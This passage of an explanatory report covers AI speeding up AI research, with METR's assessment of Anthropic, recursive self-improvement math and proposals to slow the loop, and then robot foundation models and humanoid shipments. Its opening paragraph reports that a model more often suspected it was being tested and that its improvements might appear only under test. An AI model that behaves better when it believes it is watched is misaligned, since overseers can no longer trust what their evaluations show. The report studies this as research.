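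Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only when the model suspects a test. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. That was a delay of only weeks from the date it had planned for the shelved model.

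## Whether AI systems will remove these limits by doing AI research

Frozen weights, unreliable agents and weak judgement are research problems, and AI developers now use AI to do research. Their strongest answer to every limit described so far is that models will speed up AI research and help people find the fixes, even if nobody knows them today. They argue that each better model will speed up the research further, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. In its full form, a model would build its successor with no human involvement.

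Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research argues in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that AI systems could speed up AI research. He thinks fewer than a hundred people may be driving the biggest innovations in AI, and that a company with a system as good as those people could run thousands or millions of copies of it. The article also cites interview-based research in which the speed-up ranges from 2 to 20 times.

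Faster research would bring the critics' dates forward even if they are right about what language models lack. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person in five to twenty years. If all the necessary research ran twice as fast from then on, it would finish between spring 2028 and late 2035. He may already have allowed for some help from AI, in which case the gain would be smaller.

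### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced, based on its own measurements, that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August the company's researchers were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work people give to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The figure also measures running time, so it would halve if agents did the same jobs twice as fast.

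OpenAI's figures on results are more useful. An AI classifier judged whether agents had done what researchers asked, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to intervene at least once. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. In his September essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam, who also doubts METR's trend, reads OpenAI's data on real research tasks as flat. Seven months of results graded by a classifier are too little to show whether he or OpenAI is right.

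Anthropic published its own index later in September. By its count, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. If those models overrate Claude's part, the 26% is too high, but Claude's share has probably still risen since February.

Anthropic has also reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021 to 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" (quoted in Techzine's *Anthropic's AI fearmongering isn't what it appears to be*). In a July note, METR (2026) calculated what the figure would imply if each line of code were as good as before. Under every standard economic model it tried, researchers would be more than twice as productive. In the Cobb–Douglas model,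 for example, a researcher who used to spend half their time coding would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive.

A 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output would speed up research by less than 2.8 times, because research needs chips as well as people. If the two counted equally, the speedup would be 2.8^0.5, or about 1.7 times.

### What a quarter of the work is worth

The bottleneck formula for software releases applies to research too. With f as the share of the work that AI speeds up and s as the number of times faster that share becomes, the whole speeds up by a factor of

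1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of work sped up (f) | s = 2 | s = 10 | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Anthropic's index measures who leads the work, while f is the share of the old working time that AI shortens. The index's 26% therefore can't be used as f to conclude that AI research is about 1.3 times as fast. A researcher who asks Claude to find a bug is still leading, but the job takes less time, so f could be much larger than 26%.

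The speedup could also be smaller, because Claude may lead work that nobody would otherwise have done. In a May survey of AI users, METR (2026) separated "speed" from "value" partly because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth their time before. A hundred additional charts, for example, would raise Claude's share of the work without bringing the next model any closer.

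Claude writes so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Other jobs may take longer to automate. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating to buy a collection of undigitised scientific papers. It also notes that designing new algorithms seemed one of the jobs safer from automation until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it.

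### The doubling that METR found

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report for August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2x and called it more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of Anthropic's own indicators. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

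METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, it found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reports. METR judged that overall progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, but that it could be 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

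The 26% also isn't f, the share of the work that AI shortens, if 80% of the 0.9 gain came from AI. In that case, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With an f of 26%, the formula allows at most 1.4 times, even if Claude did its part instantly. To reach 1.7, AI would have to shorten at least two-fifths of the work. That fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about mainly using AI as an assistant and its rarely contributing entirely on its own.

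The estimated doubling depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and fall to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. Zvi takes the result very seriously in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise an unchanged pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included, three of which finished training between July and October.

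Outsiders can't check those models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

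The finding still deserves more weight than the companies' own figures, because METR takes no payment from them and some people close to the subject had expected much less. Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's staff polls deserve almost no weight. Employees estimated that the newest internal model made them 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a similar survey in an earlier Anthropic report for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

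Controlled trials may underestimate how much AI helps software developers. When METR ran one, the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most tended to be missing from the data, and in February METR (2026) concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound.

### Engineering and ideas

METR measured progress on "well-specified tasks", which are the tasks language models already do best. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, suspects in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that human researchers usually specify these tasks, working towards goals that executives set. He calls this weak recursion and compares it to Iron Age smiths using iron tools to make more iron. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and build its own successor, and he sees almost no evidence of that at either company.

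Ball also thinks METR's finding leaves out the growth in inference compute, the computing a finished model uses when it works. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but agents that write code and analyse experiments run on inference compute, which companies have expanded enormously. Some of the gain may therefore last only as long as companies can keep buying more chips.

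Agents do much worse when they have to judge what is worth finding out. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a very similar outcome. Two cases with models from before September can't establish a failure rate, but they are consistent with METR's November test, in which models designed evaluations that its researchers judged useless, and with McCandlish's account that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

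AI systems do much better on research whose results can be checked. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and solved nearly all of the benchmark fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

Whether automated research can remove a limit depends more on how easily a laboratory can score progress on it than on the average pace of research. A laboratory could measure continual learning, for example, by giving a model a hundred related jobs with corrections and comparing its first ten results with its last ten. Agents could then try thousands of training methods against that score, although a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and testing it at full size takes a lot of computing. A laboratory can also score reliability, given enough varied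 tasks. It is much harder to score whether a report left out the right things or a manager made a wise decision, so automated research has less feedback to guide it there.

Techzine objects that people came up with the most important recent improvements, including systems that look up documents before answering, the harnesses around agents, and models that reason before they answer. Developers can reply that automated research can matter without producing the next such idea, because if agents do the engineering, people can test many more of their own ideas.

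### When the process feeds itself

Faster research brings human-level AI forward. Recursive self-improvement could bring it forward much more, but only if each gain leads to another that is at least as large. Good ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances, so AI has to speed up research by more than this difficulty slows it down.

Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of the total research effort to date brings r doublings of AI's research capacity. Each doubling of effort then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it. The doublings speed up if r is above 1, slow down if it is below 1, and keep a constant pace if it is exactly 1. In the table, the first doubling takes a year.

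| Doublings of capacity per doubling of effort (r) | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That can't happen, so a shortage of chips, electricity or something else would have to slow the doublings.

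AI doesn't do all the research today, which makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose a 1% rise in AI's capacity raises total research effort by only a%. Self-sustaining acceleration then requires a × r to exceed 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version, in which the outcome depends on the product of such responses around each feedback loop. Its rough calculation, from September, suggests that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

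The bottleneck formula shows why a can be small. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the remaining 20% takes up most of the time. Speeding AI up by another 1% then speeds up the research by only about 0.29%, so r would have to be more than 3.5. Faster models alone won't meet the condition, because AI also has to take over more of the work. The rise in Anthropic's index from under 1% to 26% may therefore matter more than its current level.

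METR's doubling doesn't show that the condition holds, because a company can double its pace once by adopting a powerful tool and then stay at the new speed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a related threshold mathematically and adds that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that it has been crossed. Large spending on chips can produce rapid growth without self-sustaining feedback. A self-sustaining loop can also go unnoticed at first, because a new model takes time to affect the research that follows it.

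Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on its assessment, draws a more urgent conclusion from the same evidence. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly caused by AI. Anthropic told investors it might "imminently" meet that definition, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cunningham and colleagues thought the acceleration was not yet compounding, although they wrote before METR published its evidence.

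METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data to further progress in the next 12 months. It said it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Anthropic has argued that chip factories, power grids and the bandwidth between chips may limit progress more than intelligence does, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

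Other researchers expect AI systems to start building their own successors a little later. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that an AI will be able to do this without people by the end of 2028. In September he published a paper with more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. That is close to OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher. An AI that completes long projects chosen by somebody else would still fall short of full recursive self-improvement.

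### Slowing the loop on purpose

Several people who expect this now want to slow it down. Pachocki hopes the whole industry will slow and wants mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, though not fully autonomously, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside the laboratories with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments extend the effort to other countries, including authoritarian ones.

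In the second part, on November 30, Amodei wrote that full recursive self-improvement doesn't exist yet but may be possible in the near future. He wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, with a qualified agency able to extend the wait. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that he still considers a general halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

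Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic voluntarily keeps any newly trained model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, but this overstates its effect. A control rod absorbs neutrons so that each fission triggers fewer new ones, whereas a waiting period delays each generation of models without reducing its gain. Still, a 90-day wait would have kept the model that Anthropic finished training in July out of this research until October, when the company was finishing its third new model since the start of summer.

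Companies may also move their computing to work that a rule doesn't cover. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after finding that it might have critical cyber abilities. Computing for Astra-class training fell by 59% in the following week, but about 85% of the freed computing went to other models.

A six-week delay is about a third of the time METR's time horizons have recently taken to double, and far less than the gap between Hassabis's predicted dates and the critics'. A legally required wait of two or three months for every major model would delay progress more, and an agency that kept extending the wait could delay human-level AI by years even if no technical limit did. Forecasters who give a year for AGI seldom mention whether they expect such a law.

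## Whether advances in language models carry over to robots

AI agents can run thousands of software experiments overnight, but a robot learning to fold shirts needs a real shirt and a minute or more for every attempt. Robot makers still rely on language models, both by reusing the knowledge stored in the models and by copying how developers trained them. The result is usually a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements.

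### From camera image to movement

The San Francisco start-up Physical Intelligence released one of the better documented models, π0.7, in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a network of about five billion weights that works in four steps:

1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, and a few frames from the preceding seconds. It also receives the positions of the robot's joints and a written prompt, which might give the task as "peel vegetables" and the current step as "pick up the peeler".
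2. The largest part of the network, with four billion weights, interprets all this. It started out as Gemma 3, a Google model that had already learned from images and text.
3. A smaller part, the action expert, reads the first part's internal results and produces the next 50 commands for the arms. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so this is one second of movement.
4. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of those commands, and the model plans again from new images.

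The language model's knowledge enters at the second step. The roboticist Benjie Holson used to doubt that it would help much, because putting the steps of making tea in order is easy compared with picking up the teapot. He told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that a model trained on text and images has already learned what a teapot is, so its robot training doesn't have to start with basic geometry.

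The action expert has to choose between movements that would each work. If a robot can grasp a cup from the left or the right, a network that learned the average of its examples would reach for the middle and knock the cup over. The action expert avoids this with a method called flow matching. In training, it sees blends of a recorded movement and random noise,

x = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × movement

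where τ lies between 0 and 1, and it learns to predict the difference, movement − noise. In use, it starts from pure noise and takes five steps, each a fifth of the predicted difference. One random start may lead to a grasp from the left and another to a grasp from the right.

Training on movements could also damage what the large part of the network learned in earlier training. Physical Intelligence therefore converts recorded movements into tokens and trains the large part to predict them, much as it was trained to predict words. The company uses the action expert's errors to update only the action expert.

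Two other models help while the robot works. One breaks the task into short written instructions. The other, which Physical Intelligence adapted from an image generator, draws what the scene should look like when the current step is finished. The picture can show how to hold the handle, a detail missing from an instruction like "Open the fridge door."

### Learning from operators, film and failures

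An operator steers the robot through a task, often hundreds of times, while the robot records the camera images and the operator's commands. Training then makes the model more likely to output those commands when given those images. Physical Intelligence also trains on first-person video of people, ordinary images and text from the web, and recordings of its earlier models at work, including their failures.

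Copying failures would normally make a robot worse, so the company labels each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

Ai and colleagues tested whether this lets a model benefit from more data. They sorted their laundry recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%. With labels, performance kept improving as the data grew, even though the average recording got worse. Without labels, extra data could reduce performance. In another experiment, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt the model's performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

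### A gap of 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist, puts the gap between text and robot data at 100,000 years, roughly the time a person would need to read everything that trains a large language model. The lower of LeCun's two token counts gives about the same answer:

- 20 trillion tokens at 0.75 words each make 15 trillion words.
- At 240 words a minute, reading them takes 62.5 billion minutes, or about a billion hours.
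- That comes to about 119,000 years without a break.

Robot recordings add up to far less time. *ActionCodec2* (2026), a paper on turning movements into tokens, cites a Xiaomi model trained on more than 100,000 hours of them, which is about 11 years, or one ten-thousandth of the reading time.

Robot makers hope to close the gap with data factories, workers who wear sensors, and fleets of deployed robots. The operations in the table are hypothetical.

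| Source | Hours recorded per year | Time to reach a billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Data factory: 100 robots, 16 hours a day, 300 days a year | 480,000 | About 2,100 years |
| 1,000 workers wearing sensors full time | 2 million | 500 years |
| 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day | 73 million | 14 years |
| 100,000 robots working 20 hours a day | 730 million | 1.4 years |

Only large fleets of robots would come close, and they don't exist yet. According to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in Hindustan Times, more than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research.

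Fleet hours would also be less useful than they look, because most of them would show the same jobs again. The San Francisco start-up Asimov sends a cleaner covered in sensors to a customer's home and charges nothing for the first three hours, but later visits start at $10 an hour because a second recording of the same kitchen is less valuable. Asimov also pays people to wear sensors at their ordinary jobs, and sometimes offers to cover a worker's whole salary if the work is interesting enough.

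Goldberg's figure shows how far robotics is from copying language-model training at full scale, but not how much data a useful robot needs. An hour of reading and an hour of folding are hardly equivalent as training data, and a robot model that starts from Gemma doesn't have to learn about the world from movements alone.

### Why a robot can sprint but not hammer

Robots can practise thousands of times faster in simulation than in the real world, and this has worked very well for running. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human has, according to Understanding AI (2026). A year earlier the fastest robot took more than 20 seconds. The robotics researcher Alan Fern told Scientific American that this year's running robots were probably trained in simulation too, but that the progress came from engineering and investment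 and involved "no scientific advance" in how robots walk.

Running and dancing are well suited to simulation because very little in the surroundings reacts to the robot. "The floor doesn't do anything," Brian Machado, who runs the robot maker Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, compares robots that run and dance to a blind gymnast. They carry out a practised routine perfectly but crash when an unexpected kerb or a small child gets in the way.

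Objects do react, and a simulator has to get the reaction right. To hold something between two fingers by friction alone, each finger must press with a force of at least

N = m × g / (2μ)

where m is the object's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures how well the fingers grip the surface. For a half-kilogram object and a μ of 0.5, that is 4.9 newtons. If the real surface is slightly smoother, with a μ of 0.4, the robot needs 6.1 newtons, and the object it held in simulation slides out of its grip. Developers can vary μ during practice so that the robot learns to squeeze harder. That works for a tin of beans but may crush a paper cup.

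Some developers are replacing hand-built simulators with learned world models. Unlike the kind LeCun wants, these generate something like an interactive video of a scene. Makers of self-driving cars already train with them. They reproduce messy real places better than hand-built simulators do, but they struggle with situations missing from their own training data, so people still have to record those situations in the real world.

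A humanoid's performance on stage is very weak evidence of its usefulness at work. Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reported that humanoids broke sprint records but struggled to hammer nails. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica (*The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, 2026) that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do whatever a human dancer can, and that many start-ups exploit this to raise money. When a writer for Quanta Magazine (2026) asked him in March 2026 whether Agility's Digit could manage any stairs or doorway, he said, "Not reliably."

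### Holson's fifteen chores

Holson, who formerly worked at Google X and is now at OpenAI, also considered the dancing and boxing irrelevant. In September 2025 he published a "Humanoid Olympics" of 15 chores, such as walking through a self-closing door and turning a sock inside out. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence posted videos of its robots doing most of them, including cleaning peanut butter off their own grippers. Understanding AI counts 10 successes and Scientific American 11, probably because they differ on whether to count an orange that the robot peeled with a metal tool, which broke the rules.

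Physical Intelligence reports in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that most tasks took under nine hours of new data. For the sock task, the team used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours. The company ran the tests itself, with simple grippers and, for some tasks, a stationary robot. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, each finished chore took a robot 8 to 19 times as long as a person.

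In a comparison the company ran alongside these tests, knowledge from text and images was far from enough without broad practice on robots. The company gave the same new data to a standard model that had learned from images and text but not from robots. That model completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through them on average, compared with 72% for the robot model.

Holson had assumed that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would need force sensors, but the robots had none. A wrist camera let them see how the knife bent and the bread gave way. This counts against Brooks's argument about touch for such chores, at least at a 52% success rate.

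In January 2026 Holson set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, including driving a nail flush into wood, catching a thrown egg and putting a duvet into its cover. He allows a robot ten times as long as he needs, which gives it 46 minutes for the duvet. By early September, more than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them. This is weak evidence that the tasks are hard, because companies may not have tried them, but most of the tasks on his first list were solved in half that time.

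### New tasks and unfamiliar robots

A robot that can turn one sock inside out may fail with another sock, on a different table or under different lights. Holson told Scientific American that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. At that rate, if one sock takes eight hours of data, any sock might take 80 hours, any sock in any room 800, and most laundry 8,000. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours would cover about a dozen household jobs. The robot-model companies are betting that jobs share skills, so that a robot needs far less data to learn a second job than it needed for the first.

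Physical Intelligence's own tests of π0.7 partly support that bet. The model often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them. In one test, it folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its laundry data came from smaller and lighter ones. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators steering the same arms through the task for the first time. The comparison slightly favors the model because people fold shirts much better with their own hands, but the operators had an average of 375 hours' experience.

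π0.7 also tried to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. Told only to load the sweet potato, it made a few false starts and did part of the job, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The team then trained the planning model on those spoken instructions, and the robot could do the task alone at about the same standard, with no further demonstrations.

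It is uncertain whether the air fryer was new to the model. After a long search, the researchers found two of their own recordings in which a robot closed an air fryer, and some related material in a public dataset. According to Business Ghana, Lucy Shi, who worked on the model, said it was very hard to tell where its knowledge came from or where it would fail. The researchers admit in their paper that π0.7 may mostly be "remixing" skills from other situations, and argue that this is what generalisation consists of. Critics and defenders of language models have the same dispute about mathematics, although a proof, unlike loading an air fryer, can be new to people as well as to the model.

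On August 20, 2026, Generalist announced that its latest model could do a new task after one human demonstration. About a week later, Skild AI said its model S1 could learn tasks of up to ten minutes from a single video. If these claims hold up, the number of examples a new task needs has fallen from 176 to one in eight months. But both companies tested their own models, and Understanding AI reports no success rates for either. A task that closely resembles the training data may need only one demonstration because the model has already learned part of it.

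Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, considers the problem of changing backgrounds basically solved, at least for his company. But he says a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip may still not know what to do with a backpack with buckles.

Robots in commercial use are further behind. In May, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot pick boxes of medicine off warehouse shelves. Galbot had to train the robot on every new product, which the company said took five minutes per item. That is quick, but the robot is still far from recognising new boxes without training.

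### A language model at the controls

The Economist, in the report that Hindustan Times reprinted, describes a more direct transfer. OpenAI did not design GPT-6 Astra to act in the physical world, but when connected to a robotic arm and given video from the robot's point of view, Astra can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The report doesn't say who set this up or how often it worked.

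Painting is a favourable test because the canvas stays still, a bad stroke breaks nothing, and the model can stop to look at its work for as long as it needs. Catching an egg allows no such pauses. Physical Intelligence trains π0.7 to cope with delays of at most 240 milliseconds, and this limit is one reason to control a robot with a fairly small network. The painting suggests that a general model can plan physical work and correct its own mistakes when it has time, but it provides very little evidence about fast or delicate work.

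### Tasks longer than a few minutes

Today's best demonstrations show robots doing jobs that take a person several minutes at most, while assembling a bed or painting a room takes hours. Even the tasks that Holson called "long horizon", such as frying an egg and taking out the rubbish, take about five minutes or less.

Errors accumulate over a long job, as they do for software agents. A robot that succeeds at 70% of its steps, the middle of π0.7's range on new tasks, would complete ten in a row only 3% of the time. It can often retry a failed grasp, but it can't undo some mistakes, such as dropping an egg.

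Memory is another limit. A robot's sensors can produce up to a terabyte of data a day, far too much to hold in context the way a language model holds a document. Physical Intelligence's method compresses what the robot has seen into text, which lets the robot remember up to 15 minutes. The company announced in March 2026 that this made tasks of more than ten minutes possible.

Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, thinks robot companies should supply skills that last five to ten minutes. Like Pantograph's Alex Gajewski, he expects general-purpose AI to do the long-term planning. METR's time horizons make that expectation reasonable. Understanding AI objects that people learn things during a small job that change the whole plan. For example, someone fitting kitchen cabinets who finds that a wall isn't straight will change the order of the work. If one model plans and another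 controls the robot's movements, the second has to detect the crooked wall and pass that information to the first.

### Whether more of the same data will do

Critics doubt that the present method will produce a general-purpose robot at any scale. LeCun said at Davos in January that none of the companies building humanoids had any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an October report by MIT Technology Review. He argues that methods that worked for language don't work for robots. Hurst calls the premise that more data is the answer fundamentally flawed. His view carries extra weight because his company sells humanoids and would gain if the premise were true.

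The companies' best reply is that results have improved with each model. On Physical Intelligence's website, a customer that packs online orders reports considerable gains in speed and reliability from π0 to π0.5 and again to π0.6. But this is a testimonial published by the seller, and it covers only one kind of job. The experiment with varied data is stronger evidence because it shows improvement on tasks for which the company collected no data.

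The two sides are also closer on method than their statements suggest. π0.7 includes a model that draws the next scene, which is a rough version of LeCun's world models. In one test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although its recorded demonstrations showed only the reverse, and the drawn scenes were critical to its success. LeCun would call drawing whole pictures wasteful, but the companies no longer rely on demonstrations alone.

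The 2025 results led one sceptic, Holson, to shorten his forecast for home robots. He used to think they were at least 15 years away, but in early 2026 he said at least six. Hurst expects it will be ten years before robots do useful work in homes. Even Holson's earliest date, 2032, is three years after the latest year Hassabis now gives for human-level AI.

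## From robot demonstrations to mass deployment

Robot makers already sell thousands of humanoids, but mostly to customers who don't need them for manual work. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The table uses that total and Counterpoint's breakdown by use, which appears in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

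| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Data production and research | 27% | 5,900 |
| Guiding visitors and other services | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

Orders from entertainers and laboratories are weak evidence that humanoids are ready for manual jobs, because these buyers might want a robot that couldn't do such work. The orders still help manufacturers by funding factories and lowering the price of parts. Many of these sales are of small, cheap models. Unitree's G1 starts at about $16,000, while its H1 costs about $90,000, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* (2026).

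### Counting humanoids

Other counts for the same six months differ widely. Smart Analytics Global found 19,100 humanoids worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese makers alone had shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Part of the disagreement is over whether robots on wheels count as humanoids. AgiBot led Counterpoint's ranking with 9,700 robots, including some on wheels, and Unitree came next with just over 7,000. El Diario Web reports that Unitree doesn't accept wheeled robots as humanoids. Brooks predicted that the word "humanoid" would come to include them.

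The firms also seem to disagree about what the robots do. Smart Analytics Global put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint puts factories and warehouses at about 18%. Both figures could be right if Smart Analytics Global counts paid performances and reception work as commercial, because Counterpoint's listed uses other than data production and research total 70.3%. Quoting the 70% as the share of humanoids doing factory work would probably overstate that share about fourfold.

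Omdia estimates that more than 13,000 humanoid robots were shipped in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), while the research firm Interact Analysis estimates that more than 20,000 were built. Only about 10% of those 20,000, or some 2,000 robots, went into real-world applications, according to *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026). IDC (2026) estimates that more than 85% of deployments in 2025 were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

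Counterpoint's count of 3,900 robots for factories and warehouses in six months suggests that industrial use is growing fast, though research firms count differently. The figure doesn't show how many of those robots work without the maker's staff nearby. Counterpoint expects more pilots to turn into mass deployments in the second half of 2026. The Chinese maker UBTECH has raised its 2026 shipment target for its Walker S robots to 5,000, up from between 2,000 and 3,000.

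### The Optimus schedule

Tesla has announced much larger numbers than any rival but shipped far fewer robots than the Chinese leaders. At an event in October 2024, its Optimus robots served drinks, and Musk told guests the robots would "walk among you". Understanding AI concludes that people were apparently controlling the robots remotely.

Musk then predicted that Tesla would make 5,000 robots in 2025, according to a Verge report copied in TechYes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* (2026). Omdia estimates that Tesla shipped a few hundred or fewer. Early in 2026 Tesla promised to unveil a third-generation Optimus by the end of March and start its first production line before the end of the year. It started the production line on time. It had still not shown the newest version to the public in late October, according to iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (2026).

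Tesla stopped building its Model S and Model X cars in Fremont, California, to make room for the Optimus line. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites unofficial figures from The Information that put weekly output at a few dozen robots in the second quarter and several hundred in August. Tesla kept most of them for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories did specific programmed tasks in closely supervised areas, and they were not the version Tesla plans to sell.

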